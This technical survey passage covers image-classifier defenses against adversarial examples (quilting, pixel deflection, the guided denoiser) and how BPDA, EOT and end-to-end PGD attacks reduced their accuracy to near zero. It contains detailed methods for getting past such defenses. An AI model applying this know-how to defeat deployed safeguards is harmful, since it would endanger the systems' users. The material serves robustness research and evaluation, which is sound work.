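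Broad changes to an image have a similar effect under the different random masks used in total variation minimization. In a smooth region, each output pixel is close to an average of the kept values around it. If the attacker raises the whole region by 0.01, that average rises by about 0.01 whichever half of the values the mask keeps. Perturbations that depend on particular pixels succeed under some masks and fail under others, so their contributions cancel when the attack averages over masks, and the attack favors broad changes. Image quilting replaces each patch with one of ten candidates that all resemble the attacked patch, so brightening the input tends to brighten the replacement whichever candidate the defense picks.

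The cropping and rescaling defense averages its predictions over 30 random crops, so an attacker who backpropagates once through the whole system gets nearly the same gradient as from EOT with 30 draws.

In *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018) retested cropping and rescaling along with two other random defenses, and defeated all three with attacks using BPDA and EOT. Adding more randomness made the attacks need more iterations or larger perturbations, and Sharad and colleagues suggest that random defenses could still be useful where an attacker has to work in real time or keep the distortion very small. Athalye and colleagues reject the argument about extra time, because they think a defense is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. Requiring larger perturbations does improve robustness by the usual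 measures, but the gain can't have been large for the defenses of Guo and colleagues, where the perturbations were 1.3 intensity steps.

The slowdown from quilting can still matter in practice. Quilting is slow enough that Guo and colleagues recommend transforming the training images in advance. An attack that quilts an image 10,000 times would search the database about 53 million times, which is a lot of computation for one image but still feasible.

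Randomness can also make a defense weaker. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) considers an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly. An image that fools the system in only 10% of random draws has an 88% chance of fooling it at least once in 20 attempts, whereas a deterministic defense gives the same answer every time. The paper finds that randomness is often unnecessary for robustness and recommends avoiding it where possible. However, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Decoupled Visual Representation Masking* (2024) suggests that existing methods are not random enough, and lists preprocessing that survives expectation attacks as a direction for future research.

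### Keeping the quilting process secret

Athalye and colleagues mention in a footnote that, according to Guo and colleagues, quilting may be stronger if the attacker doesn't know exactly how it works. The defender could, for example, keep the patch database secret. Without the database, the attacker can't run the real transformation to check whether a perturbation changes the selected patches as intended.

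A defender could keep the patch database secret without relying on the defense itself staying secret. Guo and colleagues criticize other defenses for violating Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure when the attacker knows everything about it except the key. The patch database could serve as a key, since the defender can replace it by sampling another million patches.

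Keeping the patch database secret may add little protection. The straight-through gradient doesn't use the database in the backward pass, and for the forward pass an attacker could build substitute databases from public photographs. The attacker could average over several of these to account for not knowing the real one. Two databases of a million ordinary patches should produce similar quilts of the same picture. If so, many adversarial images made with the substitutes would also fool the real system. Athalye and colleagues report no experiment on this, so it remains an open question.

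## Pixel deflection with wavelet denoising

Pixel deflection, which Prakash and colleagues presented in 2018, replaces about one in a thousand pixels and then lightly smooths the image, whereas image quilting replaces every pixel. In their experiments, it restored the correct label to most attacked ImageNet images and lowered accuracy on clean ones by less than 2 percentage points. Athalye and Carlini reduced its accuracy to 0% the same year.

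The defense rests on two premises. The first is that classifiers tolerate natural noise, such as the specks a camera sensor produces. The second is that most attacks perturb the whole image, regardless of where the object is, while a classifier responds most strongly to the region that contains the object. If both are true, noise in the background should disturb the perturbation more than it disturbs the classification.

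### Replacing pixels away from the object

The defense picks a pixel at random, picks a second one at random from a square window around it, and copies the second pixel's value into the first. With the window set to 10, the second pixel is at most 10 rows and 10 columns away. Prakash and colleagues also tried replacing the pixel with the mean, minimum or maximum of its window. Average accuracy over six attacks was 87.5% with a random neighbor, 72.3% with the mean, and about 64% with the minimum or maximum.

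To keep most replacements off the object, the defense estimates where the object is. The last convolutional layer of a network produces a stack of coarse grids, each of which responds to some visual feature at each position. If f_k(x, y) is the response of grid k and w_k^c is the weight of that grid for class c, the class activation map is

$$M_c(x, y) = \sum_k w_k^c\, f_k(x, y)$$

The map is high where the image contains evidence for class c. Normally one would use the map of the most probable class, but in an attacked image that class is probably wrong. Prakash and colleagues observed that attacks usually change the top class and leave the other likely classes in place, so they averaged the maps of the top five, halving the weight each time:

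$$\widehat{M}(x, y) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \frac{M_{c_i}(x, y)}{2^i}$$

They call this the robust activation map and rescale it to a maximum of 1. The defense then replaces a candidate pixel that has map value v with probability 1 − v. It replaces a candidate at 0.9, which is probably on the object, 10% of the time, and a background candidate at 0.1 90% of the time.

The name "robust activation map" is a slight overstatement, because the top class carries 16/31 of the total weight, or 52%. After a successful attack, the wrong class therefore has slightly more influence on the map than the other four combined. An attacker who changed all five classes could influence the map even more, but the map only determines where about a hundred pixel replacements go.

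An earlier defense by Luo and colleagues removed the background altogether. That required the object's true coordinates and hurt accuracy on classes that networks recognize partly by their surroundings, such as airplanes against the sky. Replacing a few background pixels avoids both problems.

### Smoothing with wavelets

Replaced pixels can stand out as specks, so the second half of the defense removes fine noise. It converts the image to one brightness and two color channels, as JPEG does, and applies a wavelet transform to each. Prakash and colleagues used the simplest wavelet, db1 or Haar, which describes each 2-by-2 block by its average and its horizontal, vertical and diagonal differences. The transform then treats the averages as a smaller image and repeats the process, so each level describes coarser detail than the last. The differences with the same scale and direction form a band.

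The transform loses nothing by itself. The smoothing comes from soft thresholding, which moves every difference c toward zero by an amount T and sets it to zero if it is smaller than T:

$$S_T(c) = \mathrm{sign}(c)\,\max(0,\ |c| - T)$$

With T = 0.02, a difference of 0.05 becomes 0.03 and a difference of −0.015 becomes 0. The defense then inverts the transform and converts the channels back to red, green and blue.

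The threshold comes from BayesShrink, a method that Chang, Yu and Vetterli (2000), in *Adaptive Wavelet Thresholding for Image Denoising and Compression*, developed for removing random noise from photographs. Each band gets its own threshold,

$$T = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_x}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and σ_x is that of the clean image's differences in the band. Chang and colleagues estimate both from the noisy image, whereas Prakash and colleagues treat σ as a setting and use 0.04. A detailed band with σ_x = 0.08 then has a threshold of 0.02. In a smoother band with σ_x = 0.02, the threshold is 0.08 and the difference of 0.05 would also disappear.

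Chang and colleagues showed that this simple formula comes within 5% of the lowest achievable expected error over the range of image statistics they tested. But they assumed Gaussian noise that is independent of the image, and an attacker's perturbation is neither. Random noise has the same strength in every band of an orthogonal wavelet transform. If an attacker instead aligns a perturbation of 4/255 with the wavelets of one band at level j, every difference in that band moves by

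$$2^{j} \times \frac{4}{255}$$

This is 0.031 at the finest level but 0.125 at the third. Photographs also tend to have larger differences in the coarse bands, which lowers the threshold there. If a difference is above the threshold both before and after the attack, soft thresholding subtracts the same T each time, so the whole change remains. The method also does not alter the coarsest averages, so it does not remove broad changes in brightness.

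### Results against attackers who ignored the defense

Prakash and colleagues drew 1,000 images from the ImageNet validation set and kept the roughly 760 that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. They used 300 other images to choose the defense's settings, and kept 100 deflections, a window of 10 and σ = 0.04 for every attack. Because the defense is random, they also ran it ten times per image and took the most common prediction. All the attacks were untargeted, and the attacker computed them on the classifier without the defense.

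| Attack | No defense | One run | Ten votes | Size (normalized L2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98.3% | 98.9% | 0 |
| FGSM | 20.0% | 79.9% | 81.5% | 0.05 |
| Iterated FGSM | 14.1% | 83.7% | 83.7% | 0.03 |
| DeepFool | 26.3% | 86.3% | 90.3% | 0.02 |
| L-BFGS | 12.1% | 88.0% | 91.6% | 0.02 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 4.8% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 0.04 |

L-BFGS is an early attack that, like Carlini and Wagner's, searches for a small perturbation. Enlarging the FGSM perturbation to 0.12 reduced accuracy with one run to 61.5%.

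The accuracies without a defense suggest that these attacks were weak. DeepFool left an undefended classifier with 26.3% accuracy, and even at a size of 0.08 it left 8.0%. Guo and colleagues had fooled a ResNet-50 on nearly all images with the same attack. Shin and Song's ten-step attack left an undefended ResNet-50 with 0.2% accuracy at 3/255.

Prakash and colleagues wrote that they left out PGD because it does not scale well to large images. This is a strange reason, since PGD is nearly the same algorithm as the iterated FGSM in their own table, with a random starting point. However, their version of iterated FGSM stops as soon as the undefended classifier gives a wrong answer, which is an important difference.

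They also compared defenses by destruction rate, the share of successful attacks that a defense undoes. Pixel deflection with both refinements scored 0.769 against FGSM and 0.981 against Carlini-Wagner, compared with 0.629 and 0.859 for Guo and colleagues' combination of cropping, total variation minimization and quilting. Random resizing and padding did better against DeepFool, scoring 0.983 to pixel deflection's 0.948. According to the caption, the attacker is not aware of the defenses, so the comparison only measures how well they undo attacks that weren't designed to beat them.

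### What each part contributed

An ablation shows that deflection did most of the work against the less subtle attacks:

| Attack | JPEG | Wavelets only | Deflection only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 98.7% | 97.4% | 98.9% |
| FGSM | 49.1% | 40.6% | 79.7% | 81.5% |
| Iterated FGSM | 49.1% | 31.2% | 82.4% | 83.7% |
| DeepFool | 67.8% | 61.1% | 86.3% | 90.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 85.5% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 98.0% |

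Adding wavelet denoising to deflection gained 1 to 4 points, including 1.5 points on clean images. The robust activation map had a similarly small effect. It raised the destruction rate of plain deflection from 0.735 to 0.746 for FGSM and from 0.880 to 0.912 for iterated FGSM, and lowered it slightly for DeepFool. The premise about object location therefore explains only a small part of the reported success.

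The choice of threshold mattered more. Replacing BayesShrink with one threshold for all bands, which increases with the number of pixels, cut accuracy under FGSM from 81.5% to 63.8%. Hard thresholding, which deletes small differences and leaves large ones unchanged, scored only 39.5% on clean images. Hard thresholding alters an image less than soft thresholding at the same threshold, so the hard-thresholding test probably used a much higher one.

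Oddly, accuracy under attack rose and then fell as the number of deflections increased. With ten deflections and the wavelet step, it was 75.7% under FGSM and 89.4% under Carlini-Wagner. With 100 deflections, both figures were about 4 points higher. With 10,000, both fell to about 70%, and clean accuracy fell to 80.3%.

Ten pixels are about 0.01% of a 299 by 299 image, so deflection cannot work by removing the perturbation. Even a hundred deflections change at most 300 of the image's 268,203 color values. In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, a perturbation of 4/255 shifts a score by about 4,200 times the average weight. Changing all 300 values by the full brightness range, in the direction worst for the attacker, would shift it by about 300 times the average weight, or 7% as much. Actual deflections shift the score far less because they copy values from nearby pixels.

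More likely, as with bit-depth reduction, many of the adversarial images had barely crossed the boundary between two categories, so a small random change moved them back. Here that applies to iterated FGSM too, because it stopped at its first success. Ordinary FGSM takes one full-size step, and its images were the hardest to restore, but 80% is still surprisingly high.

Some of the attacks, however, went past the decision boundary. In the paper's supplementary material, Prakash and colleagues show a warplane that the network classifies as a flatworm with 99% confidence and a Labrador retriever that it classifies as a tarantula with 98%. These examples illustrate the activation maps and don't show whether deflection restored the correct labels.

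Du, Yan and colleagues (2020) later reported much lower accuracy in *RAIN*. On 5,000 ImageNet images that their ResNet-50 classified correctly, pixel deflection achieved 35.7% accuracy under FGSM at 8/255, 32.0% under Carlini-Wagner and 21.0% under DeepFool. Its accuracy on clean images was also lower, 85.8% instead of 98.3%, so they may have used different settings, and the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

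### An attack that runs the defense

Athalye and Carlini attacked the code that Prakash and colleagues released. They ran PGD with a budget of 4/255 and used BPDA for the replacement step, with the real replacement on the forward pass and an approximation on the backward pass. The attack reduced accuracy to 0%.

A targeted version of the attack, with randomly chosen labels, succeeded on 97% of images. Because the defense's output varies between runs, an attack counted as successful only if the target label appeared in at least nine of ten runs. An image that reached its target label in half of all runs would pass this test only about 1% of the time. For an image that does pass, a vote over the same ten runs would also give the target label, so the voting that had raised accuracy to 98.0% under Carlini-Wagner gives no protection here.

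The attack worked with perturbations no larger than those in the original tests. For a photograph of ordinary brightness, its budget of 4/255 allows a normalized L2 dissimilarity of at most about 0.04.

Prakash and colleagues had designed the defense to be non-differentiable, so that attackers could not differentiate through it. But once the random draws are fixed, the replacement step only copies values, which makes it a linear function:

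$$g(x) = Px$$

Each row of the matrix P contains a single 1. For an untouched pixel, the 1 is on the diagonal, and for a replaced pixel, it is in the column of the neighbor that supplied the value. The Jacobian of this step is P. The choice of which pixels to replace, which depends on the image through the activation map, is the only part without a useful derivative.

Suppose deflection replaces the value of pixel p with that of pixel n, and the classifier's gradient at the two output pixels is v_p and v_n. The true gradient with respect to the inputs is 0 at p, because the defense discards that value, and v_p + v_n at n. Treating deflection as the identity function gives v_p and v_n instead. A hundred deflections cause such errors at no more than 200 of the image's 89,401 pixels (0.2%), and the gradient through this step is exact at all the others.

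The randomness is equally slight. Two runs with 100 deflections each can differ at no more than 200 pixels before smoothing, so a perturbation that works for one draw has a good chance of working for the next. The wavelet step also does little to block gradient-based attacks, because soft thresholding with a fixed threshold has a slope of 1 above the threshold and 0 below it.

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, measured how far nine transformations move an image. Pixel deflection, including the wavelet step, moved it the least, with an L2 distance of 0.0147. Its structural similarity score was 0.988, where 1 means identical images. They then ran a targeted BPDA attack on 100 images with an Inception v3, replacing the transformation with the identity in the backward pass.

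| Transformation | L2 distance from the original | Accuracy after 50 attack rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel deflection | 0.0147 | under 5% |
| Total variation minimization | 0.0338 | under 5% |
| Bit-depth reduction | 0.0709 | under 5% |
| Feature distillation (a modified JPEG) | 0.1343 | about 40% |
| Random resizing and padding | 0.2268 | about 70% |

The pattern fits the idea that the identity is a better stand-in for transformations that change their input little. Qiu and colleagues concluded that a defender should choose a transformation whose output is far from its input. But this distance protects only against that stand-in. When they also averaged gradients over random draws, accuracy with random resizing fell below 20% within 20 rounds.

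### The premise that failed

Du and colleagues also found 0% accuracy for pixel deflection under a 40-step PGD attack at 8/255, both with and without averaging over draws. Three attacks that could only query the system, with limits of 2,000 to 10,240 queries, left accuracy at about 84%, nearly the same as on clean images. The same attacks reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 2% or less.

These attackers have to infer a direction from small changes in the output, and the random replacements add noise to those changes. The defense may therefore have some value against an attacker with few queries and no access to the classifier's weights. More queries would let the attacker average out the noise, so the 84% applies only to those query budgets. They are smaller than the number of queries Uesato and colleagues' SPSA attack could use in a single step.

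These results don't refute the premise that classifiers tolerate natural noise, but that tolerance also helps the attacker. A classifier that still labels a clean image of an elephant correctly after a hundred deflections can just as easily keep labeling an attacked version "toaster", provided the attack has moved the image far enough past the decision boundary. In Athalye and Carlini's nine-out-of-ten results, the wrong labels persisted despite the defense's noise.

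The other premise, that attacks ignore where the object is, fails when the attacker knows the defense. It held for perturbations computed on the undefended classifier. An attacker who runs the defense at every step computes each gradient on an image with some background pixels already replaced and its fine detail smoothed. Changes that the defense removes no longer raise the loss, so the attack can shift toward the object or toward coarser patterns. It needs to shift very little, because the defense leaves 99.9% of the pixels in place.

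## The high-level representation guided denoiser

Liao and colleagues trained a neural network to remove perturbations, using pairs of attacked photographs and clean originals, whereas pixel deflection applies a fixed rule to every image. Their classifier kept nearly all of its accuracy under attacks that ignored the denoiser. Ordinary PGD through the denoiser and classifier together reduced that accuracy to 0%, without approximating any gradients.

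### Less noise, same mistakes

The obvious way to train a denoiser g is to penalize the difference between its output and the clean image. If x is the clean image and x* the attacked one, the loss is

$$L_{\text{pixel}} = \lVert g(x^{*}) - x \rVert_1$$

where the bars with subscript 1 stand for the sum of the absolute differences. Liao and colleagues trained two networks this way and put each in front of an Inception v3. One was an autoencoder, which squeezes the image into a smaller representation and rebuilds it from there. It lost so much fine detail that accuracy on clean images dropped from 76.7% to 58.3%. The other was a U-Net, which kept the detail but gave little protection. The table shows the U-Net's results, averaged over FGSM and a four-step iterated FGSM that both ignored the denoiser.

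| Images | Pixel error before denoising | Pixel error after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0.0150 | 76.7% | 75.3% |
| Attacked at 4/255 | 0.0177 | 0.0140 | 14.5% | 20.0% |
| Attacked at 16/255 | 0.0437 | 0.0164 | 14.4% | 13.8% |

At 16/255 the U-Net removed 62% of the pixel error, but accuracy fell slightly. In the first two rows, the denoiser's output is about as far from the original for a clean photograph as for one attacked at 4/255, yet the classifier gets 75.3% of the clean ones right and only 20.0% of the attacked ones. So the size of the remaining error matters much less than its direction, which the pixel loss does not measure.

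To see where the damage arose, Liao and colleagues measured the perturbation at each layer of the classifier. If f_l(x) is the list of values that layer l computes for image x, the perturbation level of an altered image x_p at that layer is

$$E_l(x_p, x) = \frac{\lVert f_l(x_p) - f_l(x) \rVert_1}{\lVert f_l(x) \rVert_1}$$

They averaged this over 30 images attacked at 16/255 and used images with Gaussian noise for comparison. After denoising, the perturbation was small at the pixels but grew from layer to layer. At the top layer it was far above the level for Gaussian noise and close to the level for attacked images that had not been denoised. They call this error amplification. A small growth rate is enough to cause it. If every layer enlarged the relative perturbation by 10%, 40 layers would multiply it by about 45.

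### A loss measured inside the classifier

Their solution was to compare the two images by their effect on the classifier:

$$L_{\text{guided}} = \lVert f_l(g(x^{*})) - f_l(x) \rVert_1$$

The classifier's weights stay fixed, and backpropagation passes the gradient of the loss through the classifier into the denoiser. For a small remaining error e = g(x*) − x, this loss is approximately the size of Je, where J is the Jacobian of the classifier's first l layers. If the classifier's score changes by 100 times the error at one pixel and by 1 times the error at another, an error of 0.01 produces the same pixel loss at either pixel, but a guided loss of 1 at the first and 0.01 at the second. Training therefore concentrates on the errors that the classifier would amplify.

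Liao and colleagues built three versions of this high-level representation guided denoiser, or HGD. The feature guided version compares the outputs of the last convolutional layer. The logits guided version compares the logits, the category scores that the network turns into probabilities. The class label guided version uses the ordinary classification loss instead, so it is the only one that needs the true labels.

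All three use the same U-Net as before. It has 26 convolutional layers. The first 14 reduce the image in stages to a sixteenth of its width and height, and the other 12 bring it back to full size. At each resolution a direct connection carries fine detail from the shrinking half to the growing half, which the autoencoder lacked. The U-Net's output is an estimate n(x*) of the perturbation, and the denoiser subtracts it:

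$$g(x^{*}) = x^{*} - n(x^{*})$$

If the estimate is zero, the photograph passes through unchanged, so the network never has to learn how to redraw it.

### Training and test results

To train the denoiser, Liao and colleagues took 30 images from each category of the ImageNet training set, 30,000 in total, and attacked each one in seven ways, which gave 210,000 attacked images. Four of the attacks used FGSM, three against Inception v3, Inception-ResNet v2 and a ResNet-50 individually and one against all three together. The other three attacks used iterated FGSM against all three networks, with two, four and eight steps. The perturbation budget for each image was a random whole number of intensity levels from 1 to 16.

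The tests used 10,000 photographs from the validation set. The images in the "white-box" set were made to attack Inception v3 without the denoiser, and those in the black-box set to attack Inception v4, which was not used in training. Both sets use FGSM and its four-step version.

| Defense | Clean | "White-box", 4/255 | "White-box", 16/255 | Black-box, 4/255 | Black-box, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
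| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| Pixel loss | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 72.4% | 62.0% |
| Feature guided | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Logits guided | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |
| Class label guided | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 74.5% | 71.1% |

Liao and colleagues chose the logits guided version as their default. It loses half a point of accuracy on clean images and one more point at 4/255. At 16/255 it is 10 to 11 points ahead of ensemble adversarial training. The "white-box" images in this comparison target an ordinarily trained Inception v3 without the denoiser, and the adversarially trained model has different weights, so neither system was attacked directly.

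In the last row, the class label guided denoiser does better on images attacked at 4/255 than on clean ones, which looks suspicious. An FGSM perturbation depends on the label the attacker used to compute it, so it can carry information about the correct label, an effect known as label leaking. A denoiser trained on true labels and thousands of FGSM images may have learned to use that information. Liao and colleagues describe label leaking in their background section but don't discuss it for this result.

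The test attacks also closely resemble the training attacks. Both include FGSM against Inception v3, and the black-box set uses a different network but the same method. The table is therefore good evidence that the denoiser works on new photographs, but its evidence for new attacks is weak.

The denoiser did generalize well in other respects, both to a different classifier and to object categories it had not been trained on. Liao and colleagues put the denoiser they had trained with Inception v3 in front of a ResNet, and accuracy on the "white-box" images at 16/255 rose from 38.4% to 71.7%, close to the 72.9% reached by a denoiser trained with the ResNet itself. They also trained a denoiser on 750 of the 1,000 categories and tested it on the remaining 250. Accuracy was 73.9% at 4/255 and 65.7% at 16/255, compared with about 15% without a defense.

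### A denoiser that adds noise

The guided denoiser's output was further from the clean photograph than the attacked image was. Liao and colleagues plotted the perturbation the denoiser subtracted against the one the attacker added and fitted a line. A perfect denoiser would give a slope of 1. The slope was below 1 with the pixel loss, because the network removed only part of the perturbation, and above 1 with the logits loss, where the points also scattered widely around the line.

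They concluded that the denoiser removes some of the adversarial noise and adds a perturbation of its own that pushes the classifier toward the right answer. They therefore also call it an "anti-adversarial transformer".

The guided loss allows the denoiser to restore the classifier's score while increasing the total pixel error. Suppose an attacker adds 0.01 to a pixel where the score changes by 100 times the error, which raises the score by 1. The denoiser can restore the original score by undoing that change, or by leaving it in place and subtracting 0.02 from another pixel, where the score changes by 50 times the error. The second option increases the total pixel error from 0.01 to 0.03.

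A denoiser that corrects the classifier by making small, precisely placed changes to the image depends on the same sensitivity that makes adversarial examples possible. If an attacker can influence those changes, the denoiser may push the classifier toward a wrong answer.

### Plain PGD through both networks

The denoiser is an ordinary neural network with no randomness, so an attacker who has its weights can backpropagate through it and the classifier together, without BPDA or averaging over random draws. Each attack step requires one extra forward and backward pass through the U-Net.

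Uesato and colleagues first repeated the original kind of test, using adversarial images computed on the undefended classifier, and measured 75% accuracy at a budget of 2/255. Running PGD through both the denoiser and the classifier reduced accuracy to 0% at the same budget. This 75-point drop was the largest among the five defenses they compared.

Athalye and Carlini attacked the code and trained models that Liao and colleagues released. Unmodified PGD at 4/255 reduced accuracy to 0%, and its targeted version produced the chosen label on 100% of images.

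These budgets are small compared with those in the denoiser's training data, where perturbations reached up to 16 intensity steps and only one image in sixteen had a budget below 2. The attacks succeeded because they moved the pixels in new directions, within limits that were common in the training data.

Four years earlier, in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) had trained an autoencoder to turn attacked handwritten digits back into clean ones. It cut a convolutional classifier's error rate on attacked digits from 100% to 2.6%. But when they attacked the autoencoder and classifier as a single network, they needed an average distortion of only 0.038, compared with 0.095 for the classifier alone. They warned that an attacker can always backpropagate through a preprocessing step of this kind and find new adversarial examples.

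Gu and Rigazio suspected that the autoencoder was weak because it was trained without information about the classification task. The guided denoiser is a fair test of that idea because its loss comes entirely from the classifier. It also failed, so training a denoiser with a loss from the classifier is not enough by itself.

### Why a fixed set of attacks leaves others open

Writing w for the denoiser's weights, its training solves

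$$\min_{w} \sum_{i} \big\lVert f_l(g_w(x_i^{*})) - f_l(x_i) \big\rVert_1$$

where the attacked images x* are the same from the first pass to the last. The attacker moves afterwards. With w now fixed, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{\delta \in S} L\big(f(g_w(x + \delta)), y\big)$$

and the answer depends on w. None of the training images can have been a solution to this problem, because Liao and colleagues computed them all before the denoiser existed. Training constrains the denoiser's behavior at seven attacked versions of each photograph. An attacker can change every pixel value, and gradient ascent heads for whichever combination of changes the finished denoiser handles worst. Adversarial training in the style of Mądry and colleagues differs on exactly this point, because it recomputes the attack as the weights change.

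Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) give the same diagnosis in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*. They write that a denoiser's training examples are usually static and independent of it. They also found that adding a guided denoiser can make a classifier less robust. When they put the denoiser in front of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier and attacked the whole system with PGD at 8/255, accuracy was 7.9%, compared with 43.3% for the classifier alone. Accuracy on clean images barely changed. With a classifier from a different training method, accuracy under AutoAttack (a standard collection of strong attacks) was 44.1% without the denoiser and 17.4% with it.

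A robust classifier tolerates small changes in its input, but the denoiser can enlarge them, which in effect lets the attacker exceed the perturbation budget. In one test by Zhou and colleagues, the average L1 distance between the attacked images and the originals was 7.51 before preprocessing and 18.68 after it.

Zhou and colleagues tried the natural remedy of training the denoiser on attacks against the whole system. With the original loss functions, robustness improved but stayed below that of the classifier alone. They then designed a new loss, which adds a penalty when an attack changes the classifier's internal features, and kept recomputing the attacks during training. With that denoiser, the first classifier scored 41.7% under PGD. A variant with a jointly trained denoiser and classifier scored 43.9%, compared with 43.3% without a denoiser.

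So proper training stops the denoiser from doing damage, but in this experiment the denoiser added almost nothing to a classifier that was already robust. The training also requires a new attack for every batch, which is the extra computation that purifiers were meant to avoid. The images were tiny, so the result might differ on ImageNet. Liao and colleagues had listed a version of this training as future work, with another neural network generating the attacks.

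### Attackers who do not know about the denoiser

The original results still hold for the attacker they assumed. Uesato and colleagues regard much of the reported progress against white-box attacks as illusory, but they name the guided denoiser as real progress against black-box attacks. It won the defense track of the NeurIPS 2017 competition with an average accuracy of 95.3% on the attacks submitted by competing teams. However, its accuracy against the most damaging of those attacks was only 11.8%, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018).

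Later attacks have had limited success against the guided denoiser. *RaPA* (2025) tests eight methods that compute a targeted perturbation on a ResNet-50, at 16/255, and apply it to other systems. Against the denoiser, six of the methods produced the chosen label for 0.1% to 2.6% of images, and a seventh did so for 15.2%. The paper's own method, which switches off random weights of the ResNet-50 at every step, reached 25.7%. It reached 91.2% against JPEG compression and 92.2% against bit-depth reduction, but those defenses protected a ResNet-18, so the results aren't directly comparable. The low success rates also overstate the denoiser's robustness, because a targeted attack counts as a failure when the image gets any wrong label other than the chosen one.

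Researchers still test attacks of this kind against the denoiser. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) and *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) both include it among their five standard defenses.

Liao and colleagues argue that defenses against black-box attacks are more desirable than defenses against white-box attacks because attackers rarely have access to a real system's weights. Athalye and Carlini respond that robustness against an attacker who is unaware of the defense is not useful, since any serious attacker would consider that there might be one. Under their definition, even a black-box attacker may know which defense is in place and lack only its exact parameters. They add that, in their experience, schemes that fail against white-box attacks tend to fail against black-box attacks too.

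The transfer tests don't show how the defense would fare against someone who suspects a guided denoiser, because the attackers in those tests compute the perturbation on ordinary classifiers. Someone who suspected one could train their own from the published recipe and attack through it. The denoiser's success with a second classifier suggests that independently trained copies may behave alike, in which case such an attack would probably transfer better than the ones tested. If the defender uses the released weights, the attacker can download them too and doesn't need to train a copy.

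### The defeat in later surveys

Surveys have been slow to report that the denoiser was broken. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* appeared in October 2018, months after both end-to-end attacks, yet it presents the denoiser as a way to make a model "immune" to white-box and black-box attacks.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) closely follows the original paper's abstract in its entry on the denoiser. It repeats the claim of robustness to white-box attacks and mentions neither defeat. Its table of defenses gives the denoiser's best performance as 72.2% on ImageNet, which matches the logits guided version's accuracy on black-box images at 16/255. The table also lists PGD among the attacks that the denoiser covers, but Liao and colleagues never tested that attack. The mistake probably arose because "PGD" in their paper stands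 for "pixel guided denoiser", the version trained on pixel error.

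## Telling hidden gradients from real robustness

Ordinary PGD broke the guided denoiser, but attackers needed a substitute for a missing gradient to break quilting or pixel deflection. All these defenses originally had high reported accuracy under attack. High accuracy can mean that few adversarial examples exist, or that the attack failed to find them. Athalye and colleagues catalogued ways a defense can make an attack fail and signs that an attack is failing.

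### How a defense loses its gradient

A model masks its gradients if adversarial examples exist but its gradients don't lead to them. Some networks learn to do this. Florian Tramèr and colleagues found that training against a one-step attack can make a network's gradients unhelpful close to each image, so that the attack fails while the adversarial examples remain. Athalye and colleagues reserve the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking caused by a defense's design, and distinguish three kinds.

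Shattered gradients are nonexistent or incorrect. The usual cause is a step such as rounding, but the category also covers numerical instability and differentiable steps, such as the Hyperprior codec, whose gradient doesn't give an attack a useful direction. Stochastic gradients arise when a defense draws random numbers, because the gradient for one draw is a poor estimate of the gradient of the average. Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defense repeats a computation many times, because backpropagation multiplies the gradient by another factor for each repetition. If each of 1,000 repetitions scales the gradient by 0.9, the result is so small that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero, and if the factor is 1.1, the result is too large to represent.

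BPDA deals with shattered gradients and EOT with stochastic ones. For a purifier g that runs a long optimization loop, Athalye and colleagues suggest a change of variable. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs the purifier leaves alone:

$$x = h(z), \qquad g(h(z)) = h(z)$$

The attacker then searches over z instead of x. The defended system outputs f(h(z)), which the attacker can differentiate without backpropagating through the loop.

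| Kind of obfuscated gradient | Purifiers that cause it |
|---|---|
| Shattered | Bit-depth reduction, JPEG, total variation minimization, quilting, pixel deflection |
| Stochastic | Cropping and rescaling, random resizing and padding, total variation minimization, quilting, pixel deflection |
| Vanishing or exploding | PixelDefend, Defense-GAN |
| None | Guided denoiser |

Defense-GAN replaces a handwritten digit with the closest image that a generative network can produce, which it finds by gradient descent.

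### Useless gradients and incomplete tests

The guided denoiser's gradients were sound all along. Its reported accuracy was high only because the test attacks left the denoiser out.

The same incomplete test explains the accuracies that Guo et al. and Prakash et al. published. Their transformations obstruct gradients, but their attacks never computed gradients through the transformations. By contrast, Räber et al. attacked the whole system, including the Hyperprior codec, and accuracy stayed high because the gradient was useless.

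If a test omits the defense's transformation from the attack, the evaluator can fix the test by including it. The evaluator may not notice a useless gradient, and fixing one takes more work, such as replacing the transformation with a differentiable approximation or averaging the gradient over random draws.

Uesato and colleagues proposed a quantity that covers both failures. Let R(θ) be the true adversarial risk of a model with weights θ, meaning its average loss when every image has the worst perturbation within the budget. Let R̂(θ, a) be the average loss under a particular attack a. The model's obscurity to that attack is the difference:

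$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta, a) = R(\theta) - \hat{R}(\theta, a)$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. The guided denoiser had 75% accuracy under oblivious PGD at 2/255, so its measured risk was 25%. PGD through the whole system reduced accuracy to 0%, so the true risk is 100% and the obscurity, the difference between the two, is 75 percentage points. The true risk is usually unknown, and a stronger attack gives only a lower bound on it. For random resizing and padding, accuracy fell from 36% under the designers' attack to about 1% under a stronger one, so the obscurity is at least about 35 points.

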